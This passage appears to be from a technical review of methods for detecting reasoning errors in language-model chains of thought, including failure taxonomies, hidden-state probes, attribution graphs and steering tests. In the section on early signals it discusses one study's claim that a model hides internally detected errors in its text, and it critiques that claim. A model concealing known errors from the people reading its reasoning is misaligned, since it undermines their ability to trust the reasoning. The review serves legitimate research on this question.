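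Li and colleagues define eleven kinds of failure by how a step relates to the tree. The first four below are forms of repetition, the next three of "underthinking", and the last four of unsupported deduction. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a wrong answer are twice as high in chains with that failure as in chains of the same length and task without it. The last column compares only chains for the same problem. Both columns exclude chains that ran out of tokens.

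| Failure | What the model does | Odds ratio | Same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Derives a result again | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Derivation after pruning | Builds on a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Redundant re-verification | Repeats a check although nothing has changed | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Subgoal churn | Returns to a subgoal without making progress | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still succeed | 1.07 | 0.83 |
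| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Post-answer attempt | Searches on while holding a correct solution | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that the task or its own results contradict | 10.12 | 10.25 |
| Infeasible derivation | Derives what its results do not permit | 2.90 | 4.57 |
| False rejection | Rejects, for a false reason, a hypothesis that could still succeed | 0.87 | 1.03 |
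| False verdict | Records a check that its own results contradict | 1.70 | 1.19 |

The two most extreme ratios follow largely from the definitions. Premature finalization occurs when a committed answer fails the test for correctness, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The ratio falls to 2.11 if only commitments that the model later revised are counted. Within the same problem, it falls to 1.41, which could be due to chance. At the other extreme, a post-answer attempt can occur only after the model has found a correct solution, and most such chains go on to submit that solution.

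Infeasible derivation is the most informative entry. Its definition does not mention the final answer, and its odds ratio is higher within the same problem (4.57, 95% interval 3.22 to 7.03), so problem difficulty can't fully explain it. On every task, the model's next check caught fewer than a third of these errors.

False rejection is harmful because it wastes effort. After a false rejection, the typical chain spends 37.5% of its tokens away from the rejected branch, and the model returns to that branch only about 5% of the time.

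### What the experts confirmed

Four researchers in language processing read 422 cards, each showing a flagged step with the steps around it, and judged whether the step was the failure in question. A method's precision is the share of its flagged steps that they confirmed, and its recall is the share of all confirmed steps that it flagged.

| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
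| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| Repetition | Repeated phrases | 49% | 31% |
| Repetition | Similarity of nearby sentences | 62% | 45% |
| Abandonment | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| Abandonment | Switching words | 27% | 62% |
| Post-answer attempt | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| Post-answer attempt | Redundancy after the answer | 11% | 13% |
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Unsupported deduction | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
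| Unsupported deduction | Token confidence | 11% | 11% |

For repetition, a simple similarity measure did about as well as the tree. Abandonment was hard for everyone to judge. On 11 cards, the readers could not tell from the nearby text whether the abandoned branch was still workable. After seeing the branch's history and ARBOR's verdict, they decided nine of these cases and agreed with the verdict in seven of those. People also needed more than the step and its neighbours to judge these cases, although seeing the verdict may have influenced them.

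The gap is largest for unsupported deductions, where the readers confirmed 35 of ARBOR's 45 steps, 4 of the reward model's and 5 of those with low token confidence. The recall figures add almost nothing to this, because recall is measured only against these 44 confirmed steps. ARBOR's recall is therefore 80% (35 of 44), and an error that no method flagged, or that nobody put on a card, doesn't lower any method's recall.

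### Was it a fair comparison?

ARBOR has the rules of each task and, in effect, the solution. The reward model has only the question and the chain, and token confidence doesn't depend on rules or solutions. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from a global view and how much from having the answer. Testing a checker that has the same rules and solutions, but only the last few steps of the chain, would separate the two effects.

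The thresholds put the local detectors at a further disadvantage. To match the amount of text that ARBOR flags, Li and colleagues had the reward model flag the lowest-scored 1% to 2% of steps in every chain, and token confidence the lowest 3.5% to 6%. Both detectors therefore flag text even in a flawless chain, and ARBOR finds no infeasible derivation in about 40% of ZebraLogic chains. With a fixed score cut-off, a detector could have flagged nothing in a good chain and several steps in a bad one.

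The reward model was also used outside the subject it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained this 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but two of the three tasks are logic puzzles and planning. They describe training data from which they removed every step after the first wrong one. Qwen3-8B's chains can continue for hundreds of steps after a mistake, so the reward model's training data may have included little that resembled most of the steps it scored. The difference in subject can't fully explain the results, though, because the model was no better at predicting the final answer on the 24 Game, which is arithmetic, than on the other two tasks.

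Li and colleagues also tested how well each method predicts wrong answers. Chain length and task name alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. Task name by itself gave 0.84, because Qwen3-8B solved 70% of the ZebraLogic puzzles and 78% of the 24 Games but only 26% of the PlanBench problems. The table shows AUROCs without chain length, using rates instead of counts.

| Chains from | Task name alone | Reward model | Token confidence | Five local signals together | ARBOR's failure rates |
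|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 24 Game | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| PlanBench | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| All three tasks | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

ARBOR's overall lead comes from the 24 Game. It ties with the five local signals combined on PlanBench and trails them on ZebraLogic, though the ZebraLogic difference means little with only 82 wrong answers. Premature finalization and post-answer attempts are most common in the 24 Game, and both depend on whether the model has the right solution. Some of the 0.92 may therefore reflect ARBOR's access to the solution.

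Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the tree's effect. They trained classifiers to predict, from the preceding steps, whether a failure was about to occur. One classifier had the full state of the tree, and the other had only the position in the chain and the list of operations. On the 24 Game, the tree raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 for branch abandonment and from 0.71 to 0.78 for infeasible derivation, but made no difference for post-answer attempts (0.87 with or without it). On the other two tasks, the predictions were mostly weaker. The global state seems to matter for some failures, though the margin is much smaller than 78% against 9%.

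ARBOR is also of little use for checking answers, though it is useful for explaining how chains fail. It works only where a program can decide whether a solution is still reachable, and such a program can usually check the final answer directly.

### Errors that never reach the answer

Knowing whether a step is correct doesn't tell us whether it matters. *ReasoningFlow* traces this with a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it uses. It covers 1,260 chains from five models on mathematics, science and debating questions. On average, a step has only 1.3 to 2.0 links to earlier steps. When *ReasoningFlow* used a language model to judge a step's validity, it therefore gave the model only the linked steps instead of the whole chain. So a checker may need only a few earlier steps, as long as they are the ones the step uses.

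In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the invalid steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had dropped that line of thought. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. These shares depend on the links between steps, which are hard to annotate automatically. The best annotating model reached an F1 of 0.65 against human annotations, and a missed link can make an invalid step look unconnected to the final answer.

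ARBOR's trees support the same conclusion. Only 6% to 14% of infeasible derivations, depending on the task, lay on the path to the submitted answer. But in the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers rested on an infeasible derivation, compared with 1% of right ones. Most reward models use a chain's lowest step score, which does not distinguish an error on the path to the answer from one in a branch that the model abandoned.

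Models also repair some of their errors. *ReasoningFlow* counted an average of 19.1 local checks of a recent step and 6.1 global checks of a finished answer per chain. When a local check led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a right final answer (20% against 5%). Steps were valid more often when the model commented on them favourably (78.1%) than when it expressed uncertainty about them (66.2%) or criticised them (45.6%).

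If most errors sit in abandoned branches, the size of those branches could itself be a signal. The failed-step fraction measures this size as the share of a chain's steps that belong to failed attempts. Li and colleagues report that Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort the steps into successful and failed attempts. The fraction is a global signal computed from local labels, and it does not require judging whether a step is valid.

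ARBOR reports a related figure, the share of tokens spent off the path to the submitted answer. This share was higher in wrong chains than in right ones on ZebraLogic (52% against 38%), the 24 Game (82% against 64%) and PlanBench (93% against 86%). When the three tasks are pooled, the shares are 91% and 62%, but that gap is inflated because most of the wrong answers come from PlanBench, where even right chains spend most of their tokens off that path. The figures for each task are also averages over different problems, so harder problems may account for part of the gap within each task.

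### Errors that belong to no single step

A chain can be faulty even when every step gives the correct output for its inputs. In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) had Claude write its chains as a record of named function calls, each with explicit inputs and an output. In one task, Claude judges whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as one in which the soccer player Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. A correct chain looks up Cazorla's sport (soccer), looks up where touchdowns occur (American football and rugby), and compares the two. In one faulty chain, both lookups are right, but the comparison receives "rugby" instead of "soccer" and correctly finds a match between the inputs it was given.

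They call this a non-local error. It accounted for 22.2% of the chains with wrong answers, or 2.6% of all chains across 23 kinds of task. With 30 chains per task, that is about 18 chains, and 15 of them come from three tasks: closing brackets, naming shapes from drawing commands, and spotting logical fallacies. These errors were more common in tasks where the sequence of steps varied more from problem to problem (a correlation of 0.51), but had almost no correlation with the number of steps (0.04).

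A step checker can sometimes detect a non-local error. For example, anyone who compares the inputs of the third call with the outputs of the first two will notice the rugby mistake. Other errors, in which the model follows the wrong procedure, are closer to the local-global gap in question answering, and a checker would need to see the question and the whole chain to detect them.

Cohen and Cohen also tested whether a step depends only on its stated inputs. They removed one of the two sports from the inputs of the comparison, which should have made it impossible, but accuracy stayed at about 98%. The model was evidently reading the missing sport from earlier in the chain. When they ran the comparison separately, with only its stated input, its output matched the original just 56.8% of the time. A checker that sees only the premises written in a step would reject many of the original comparisons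 as unsupported, even though the model had used correct information from a few lines earlier.

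## Do hidden states show that a step is right, or that the chain will succeed?

A checker that sees only one step can miss facts from earlier in the chain, whereas the model computes each hidden state from the question and everything written so far. This also makes hidden states hard to interpret. A hidden state may carry information about whether the latest step is valid, whether the chain can still succeed, whether it will, or only how hard the question is. A classifier that uses hidden states to predict whether the answer will be right could be relying on any of these.

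### What a probe learns

A linear probe converts a hidden state h into a probability,

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers, and w has one weight for each. To train the probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and label each example, for instance by whether the final answer was right. They then adjust w and b until the probe gives the observed labels high probabilities. They have to test the probe on other questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a hundred examples perfectly by chance. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

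The label a probe is trained on determines which direction it finds. Suppose a model has to make 17 from 2, 5 and 7. The move 2 + 5 = 7 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 7 and 7, which cannot make 17. The move 2 × 5 = 10 leaves 10 and 7, which add up to 17. A probe for valid arithmetic should score both moves alike, while a probe for whether 17 is still reachable should score 2 × 5 higher. A probe for whether the final answer is correct could score either move higher, since a model that starts with 2 + 5 can backtrack and succeed, and one that starts with 2 × 5 can still make a mistake later.

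### Reachable targets and right answers

ChainSearch, an arithmetic game that Nwadike and colleagues published in October 2026, lets researchers compare reachability with final-answer correctness. The model gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. At each move, it writes a calculation and the numbers that remain. When it abandons a line of calculation, it writes BACK and restores an earlier list. It ends with an expression for the target.

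The researchers trained their four-layer model from scratch, first on about seven million random searches and then on about 800,000 solved examples. It solved 71% of new problems, so there were still plenty of wrong chains to train the probes on.

A program can work out exactly whether a target is still reachable, but in Nwadike and colleagues' example of a dead end, the target can be reached. They say that the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 cannot make 425, yet 450 − 3 × (50 ÷ 10) − 10 = 425. This may only be a slip in the text, but if the labelling program made the same mistake, some of the reachability labels are wrong too.

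Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes one token at a time. Nwadike and colleagues trained probes on the heads and MLPs in every layer and tested them on 16,114 chains whose targets weren't in the training data. For final-answer correctness, the AUROC was well above chance early in the chain, dipped slightly, and then rose steadily to about 0.94 at the end. The curve was almost the same for chains with at most eight backtracks, so very long searches don't explain the rise. The paper doesn't include a matching curve for reachability.

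A high AUROC at either end of the curve doesn't require the model to assess its own reasoning. At the start, the model has processed little except the problem, but some problems are easier than others, so the problem alone can help predict success. Near the end, the chain contains much of the evidence, such as whether the last list of numbers includes the target.

To compare reachability with final-answer correctness, the researchers also computed a mean-difference direction for each label, subtracting the average hidden state for one value of the label from the average for the other. At attention heads, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Directions taken from probe weights were generally less similar.

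Some overlap is inevitable, because chains that can still reach the target succeed more often. If the hidden states reflected reachability and nothing else related to success, the two mean differences would have a cosine near 1. The final-answer direction therefore probably includes other information, such as the difficulty of the problem.

### Early or late?

If hidden states predict the outcome from the first step, a developer could stop bad chains almost immediately. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports such an early signal, but Sun and colleagues, who measured movement between steps, found that most of the signal appears late.

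| | Yuan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and problems | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
| AUROC early in the chain | 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840) | 0.63 |
| AUROC at the end | 0.800 | 0.83 |
| Baselines | 0.590 from the words of the first step | 0.649 from the number of steps, 0.765 from token probabilities at intermediate layers |

Yuan and colleagues' early result comes from only 89 chains, and the lower end of its interval is almost exactly Sun and colleagues' 0.63, so the two studies may not disagree. Sun and colleagues' late features reached an AUROC of 0.852 with the best layer instead of the average over layers. The spread over three training runs was 0.039, which is not a confidence interval. The AUROC was still 0.847 after they balanced the chains by length.

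Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap between the probe's 0.787 and the text classifier's 0.590 as concealment: the model detects an error internally but doesn't reveal it in the text. When asked, the model rated its confidence in wrong chains at 4.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.87 for right ones. But the text classifier uses only the words of the first step, while the hidden state also reflects the question, so the probe could do better just because the model represents some questions as hard. A fairer baseline would also include the question. The two figures may also come from different chains, since the paper gives a sample size of 200 for the text comparison and 89 for the first-step probe.

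The paper's most prominent result is an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 problems, from a probe on hidden states at the end of the chain. Agreement among five samples scored 0.823, P(True) 0.721 and stated confidence 0.674. The 0.800 in the table also comes from the last token of complete chains, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For the other four models with results on held-out problems, the AUROC was lower, between 0.72 and 0.85.

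Another reason for doubt is that Qwen2.5-72B got only 33% of the problems right, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version got 35%. Perhaps many chains ran out of tokens, or the grader could not read their answers. A probe on the last hidden state could detect either problem without any information about the reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. The 3B model produced both kinds on 18 problems, and the probe's scores for the two kinds differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which is an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are roughly normal. For three other models, the gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, or AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. This fits the probe's poor record in choosing among 12 chains for one problem.

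| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 72% |
| Probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one chain is right | 88% | 91% |

The timing also depends on the model. In the 3B model, the average probe scores of right and wrong chains were furthest apart at the first step. In the 7B model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the chain.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, found a late difference between right and wrong chains without training on correctness labels. They had language models write pairs of stories that express a concept and its opposite, such as confidence and uncertainty, and used the difference in average hidden states as a direction. On science and mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B's right and wrong chains started at similar levels of uncertainty, but only the right ones shifted sharply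 towards confidence near the end. The researchers give no AUROC for this, so the result supports the late pattern but doesn't show how well the direction would tell individual right chains from wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues' predictor also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500, to 0.64 on the exam questions of MMLU, and to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model could format its solutions freely. The predictor had apparently learned features of the "Step 1:" format as well as of correctness. Probes for the current step number transferred much better, with accuracies of 0.83 or more at the best layer. Models seem to represent their progress through a solution more consistently than their chance of success.

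### Can the chain still succeed?

A wrong final answer doesn't show when a chain went wrong, or whether the model could have solved the problem at all. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these cases by having the model continue its chains from many points. Let V(t) be the probability that a continuation from step t ends with the right answer, the quantity that Bachmann and colleagues call potential. The best value still to come is

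V*(t) = max V(u), over all steps u from t to the end.

A wrong chain is a capability gap if V* is at most 0.1 before the first step, and a near miss if V* stays above 0.1 throughout. Any other wrong chain is a PIT (the paper does not explain the abbreviation). The PIT step is the first step at which V* falls to 0.1 or below.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
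| V* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the PIT step is step 4. Step 2 looks hopeless by itself, but the chain recovers at step 3. A PIT step can also be valid. For example, 2 + 5 = 7 would be a PIT step in the game with target 17 for a model that never backtracks.

Subhnil and colleagues sampled 144,000 chains from each of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. For the wrong chains, they estimated V at about every second step by sampling 8 or 16 continuations. They limited each continuation to 4,096 tokens, although the original chains could run to about 16,000, so some capability gaps may be problems that the model could solve with more tokens.

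They then trained a small transformer as a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. It reads the hidden states of successive steps, so it can find patterns that a linear probe would not. A wrong chain counts as missed if the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| | Capability gap | PIT | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong chains, 4B model | 56% | 39% | 5% |
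| Missed by the probe, 4B model | 72% | 71% | 49% |
| Share of wrong chains, 8B model | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Missed by the probe, 8B model | 80% | 81% | 47% |

Surprisingly, the probe missed a larger share of the chains that could no longer succeed than of the near misses. A plausible explanation is that in many of these chains the model has settled on a wrong answer, while in near misses it is still undecided at the end. A probe trained on final answers may then mistake a settled answer for a right one.

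Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, using estimates of V for wrong chains, and it ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. For the 8B model, their original probe scored a random PIT above a random near miss 76% of the time, and the new one did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in how they processed and weighted the steps, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But the meaning of a score from hidden states clearly depends on how the probe was trained.

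Before testing the probes, the researchers decided that hidden states would have to beat the best method that didn't use them by 0.05 AUROC. The table also includes a test on transcoder features. A transcoder replaces an MLP and approximates its output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

| Task and measure | 4B: internal signal | 4B: best baseline | 8B: internal signal | 8B: best baseline |
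|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer (AUROC) | 0.814 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| Capability gap or PIT, hidden states (AUROC) | 0.580 | 0.618 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
| Capability gap or PIT, transcoder features (AUROC) | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| PIT step found within two steps (share) | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.429 | 0.503 |

The baseline for telling right answers from wrong ones uses only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checks or revises its work. It came within 0.04 of the probe, a much smaller gap than Yuan and colleagues found with their word-based classifier. Only the transcoder features for the 8B model met the 0.05 standard, with a lead of 0.055. On the same task, raw hidden states did worse than the best baseline.

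The baseline for finding the PIT step predicts a step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length. No single probe beat it, including one that Subhnil and colleagues trained directly on PIT steps and ran ten times. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points, but a version trained with a different weighting showed no clear advantage. Even these predictions would be too imprecise to locate an error, because each step has at least 400 tokens and a prediction within two steps covers about 2,000 tokens or more.

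The probes may have been at a disadvantage because, in about half the chains, a position error caused the state for the last step to be read from an earlier step. The PIT steps are also uncertain, because they are based on small numbers of continuations.

### The computation behind a single step

All of these probes predict whether a chain will or could succeed. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts whether each step is correct. A program labeled the steps for Boolean and arithmetic expressions, and a larger language model labeled them for GSM8K.

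Their method first replaces every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder. For each step, it then traces the model's output back to the features and earlier tokens that influenced it most. These features and tokens form the nodes of an attribution graph, and the links show their influence on each other. After removing weak links, the researchers compute summary measures, such as the number of active features, the strength of their activation and the density of the links. A classifier based on decision trees uses these measures to predict whether the step is correct.

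| Steps | Attribution graph | Linear probe | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The linear probe did little better than chance at recognizing incorrect steps, although probes in the other studies predicted final answers fairly well. The hidden states may still have contained the information. The probe used the average hidden state over the step, which can obscure a single wrong digit, and only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so it had few errors to learn from. The graphs show that the model's computation differs between right and wrong steps in ways that this probe did not detect.

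On arithmetic, the shape of the graph mattered less than the strength and influence of the features. Leaving out the measures of how nodes connect lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out the features' strength and influence lowered it to 0.883. The classifier has limited practical value on word problems, because to catch 95% of the incorrect steps in GSM8K, it would have to flag 80% of the correct ones.

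The signs of an error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions had an AUROC of 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions had 0.44. A classifier trained on all three datasets had 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.91 on arithmetic, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each.

### Why a readable signal may not affect the answer

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a hidden state might contain two numbers that both tend to be high in chains that succeed. If later layers use only the first, a probe on the second can still predict success, but changing the second will have no effect on the answer. Researchers can test whether a direction affects the model's output by steering, which means changing the hidden state along that direction and letting the model continue. In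 its simplest form, steering replaces the hidden state h with h + βu, where u is the direction and β is the strength.

Nwadike and colleagues steered the ChainSearch model with probe directions, mean-difference directions and directions optimized to make a correct final expression more probable. They tested 236 settings, varying the strength, the place in the model and how often they intervened. No kind of direction consistently helped. In the main tests on attention heads, no setting changed more than 5 of 256 problems from wrong to right. Mean-difference steering corrected 5 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. The corresponding counts were 5 and 3 for optimized steering, and 3 and 7 for probe steering at all 22 heads.

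These tests rule out large benefits but not small ones. With so few changed answers, the better results are compatible with a true gain of up to about three percentage points. The optimized directions were also found with the text of the search held fixed, so optimization could only raise the probability of the final expression, which helps little if the search never found the target.

Even if a model uses its information about reachability, adding the same vector to every problem might not help. The right move may be a multiplication in one problem and a subtraction in another, and a direction that means "the target is reachable" doesn't specify either. The model might use such information mainly to decide when to backtrack. A more direct test would be to push the state towards "unreachable" and see whether the model writes BACK more often. Steering did change how often the ChainSearch model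 backtracked, but the changes followed no common pattern across settings.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their signal is diagnostic rather than causal. Two of their four experiments don't test this. Choosing among finished chains only tests how well the probe ranks them, and asking the model to revise an answer only tests whether it can find its mistake. The steering experiment is more relevant. With ŵ as the probe direction scaled to length 1, they replaced h with

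h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ,

which removes the component along ŵ when α = 1 and reverses it when α is larger. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points, with no consistent pattern.

They also replaced hidden states in new attempts with states from a correct chain for the same problem. This lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two states lowered it to zero. But hidden states also contain information about which words should come next, so mixing states from two texts could ruin the output whatever role the error signal plays. In the same experiment, subtracting only the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. They do not mention this gain in the text, and it may be due to chance, since the percentages fit 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15.

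Other interventions have succeeded, and the method PAIR also has a positive steering result. Sun and colleagues computed the average path of correct chains through the hidden states, and pushed the model back whenever it strayed too far from that path. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those that took seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. These percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 problems and 5 more out of 65. Most chains are correct even on these longer problems, so the average correct path is probably close to the average path of all chains, and the gain may come from making unusual chains more typical. Steering towards the average of all chains would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't test it.

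Zhao and colleagues corrected a single error in a model's arithmetic. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model calculated 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. After the researchers set a strongly active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model added 7 instead and reached the right answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature influences which operation the model performs. But it is not a general feature for correctness, since suppressing multiplication would cause an error wherever multiplying is the right next step.

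A signal can also be useful even if it plays no part in the model's computation. Sun and colleagues used their probe to decide when to make the model write another step before its final answer. Doing this for every chain lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1.6 percentage points. Doing it only for the 12% of chains that the probe flagged raised accuracy by 0.9 points, correcting 26 of 90 wrong answers and making 14 right ones wrong.

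## How much of the separation is only question difficulty or length?

Most of the AUROCs reported so far compare chains that answer different questions, so they may partly reflect which questions were easy. Suppose a model writes four chains for an easy question and four for a hard one, and all chains for the same question get the same score.

| Question | Correct chains | Incorrect chains | Score of each chain |
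|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |

These chains form 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain. In nine pairs, a correct chain for the easy question scores higher than an incorrect chain for the hard question. In one pair, the correct chain for the hard question scores lower than the incorrect chain for the easy question. The other six pairs are ties between chains for the same question, and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (9 + 3)/16, or 0.75, even though the score can't separate correct from incorrect chains within either question.

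Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUROC of such a pool into two parts. With λ for the share of pairs in which both chains answer the same question,

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

In the example, this gives 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.75. If a study has only one chain per question, as in Freja and colleagues' experiments, λ is zero, so even a perfect AUROC would not show that the signal separates good attempts at a question from bad ones. Adding more chains per question barely raises λ, because pairs from different questions still vastly outnumber pairs from the same question. Zhou and colleagues tested the logit gap, the log-probability of the most probable token minus that of the twentieth most probable. Its AUROC was 0.583 for pairs from the same question, 0.801 for pairs from different questions, and 0.799 overall.

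Question difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored 192,315 chains from DeepSeek-R1 by how often the model's other chains for the same problem were right. This score uses neither the question nor the chain being scored, and for 92% of the problems it is based on only one other chain, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Most published AUROCs for probes on hidden states are between 0.79 and 0.95. The score can't be used on a new question because it requires the reference answer, but a probe with a lower AUROC on the same chains may be detecting only difficulty.

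### Probes tested within questions

The most direct remedy is to sample many chains per question and compare only those that answer the same one. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, did this with 32 chains per question, four models and three benchmarks. They trained ordinary linear probes to predict the correctness of the final answer from hidden states about 15% of the way through each chain, and tested them on new questions. The table gives the AUROC across questions, then within questions. (BBH stands for one logic task from the Big-Bench Hard collection, about the order of three objects.)

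| Model | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 0.72 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.54 | 0.71 → 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| Average | 0.68 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.52 |

The probes did little better than chance within questions, except with the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. In a related test on GSM8K, He and colleagues cut chains off early and made the model answer 128 times from that point. Almost none of the answers were right, although a probe could already predict the eventual outcome fairly well. The probe was probably detecting how hard the question was for the model.

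Bulut found the same thing earlier in the chain. A probe on the first four tokens of chains from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong chains, its within-question AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed close to 0.5 at ten token positions up to 512. The pooled AUROC dropped to 0.586 by token 16, which suggests that information about the question fades as the model writes.

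The outcome of some chains can be predicted early. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, and three of the probes had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three problems, the wrong chains were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model had given its wrong answers with hardly any reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a within-question AUROC of 0.74 from the first 48 tokens, on 73 pairs of answers. But a simple classifier that used only the words in those tokens did equally well, so the hidden states were not needed.

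The gap between pooled and within-question results depends partly on which questions each one covers. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong count towards the pooled figure but can't contribute to the within-question one. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues computed how often the question with higher accuracy in a pair also had higher average certainty. For the logit gap, the figure was 0.740 on all questions and 0.666 on those with both right and wrong chains. The within-question AUROC was 0.615, and the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 could be chance. A test set with many very easy and very hard questions will therefore make almost any signal look better.

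### Training on pairs from the same question

He and colleagues also propose a method, PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning), that learns only from chains for the same question. To compare two chains, it first has to match their steps. Step 3 may be the main calculation in one chain and still part of the set-up in another, so PAIR matches steps by relative position. It uses K phases, where K is the most common number of steps in the training chains, and puts step j of a chain with L steps into phase

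1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1)/(L − 1)).

With K = 5, the steps of a three-step chain go into phases 1, 3 and 5. A seven-step chain fills all five phases, with two steps each in phases 2 and 4.

For each phase, PAIR learns a linear score s from pairs of hidden states, h⁺ from a correct chain and h⁻ from an incorrect chain for the same question. It minimizes

−Σ log σ(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻)),

plus a penalty on large weights. Anything that shifts all of a question's scores by the same amount cancels out in the difference. If a hard question lowers the score of each of its chains by 3, the sum stays the same, so PAIR gains nothing by learning to recognize hard questions.

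The table gives averages over the four models. The ordinary probes were trained on one chain per question, labelled by its final answer. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers when each method picked one of 32 chains.

| Method and position | AUROC within questions: GSM8K | MATH | BBH | Best of 32: GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, a quarter of the way through | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 84.2 | 61.0 | 85.7 |
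| Ordinary probe, just before the answer | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 79.3 | 70.8 | 93.0 |
| PAIR, last phase | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 88.1 | 73.3 | 96.3 |

On MATH and BBH, most of PAIR's lead over the early probe comes from reading the chain later, since an ordinary probe applied just before the answer does nearly as well. The rest may come from training on pairs, or from training on up to 32 chains per question instead of one. The phases probably matter little here, because the last phase usually contains just the last step. He et al. don't report a majority vote over the same 32 chains on these benchmarks, so it is unclear whether PAIR would beat this usual baseline.

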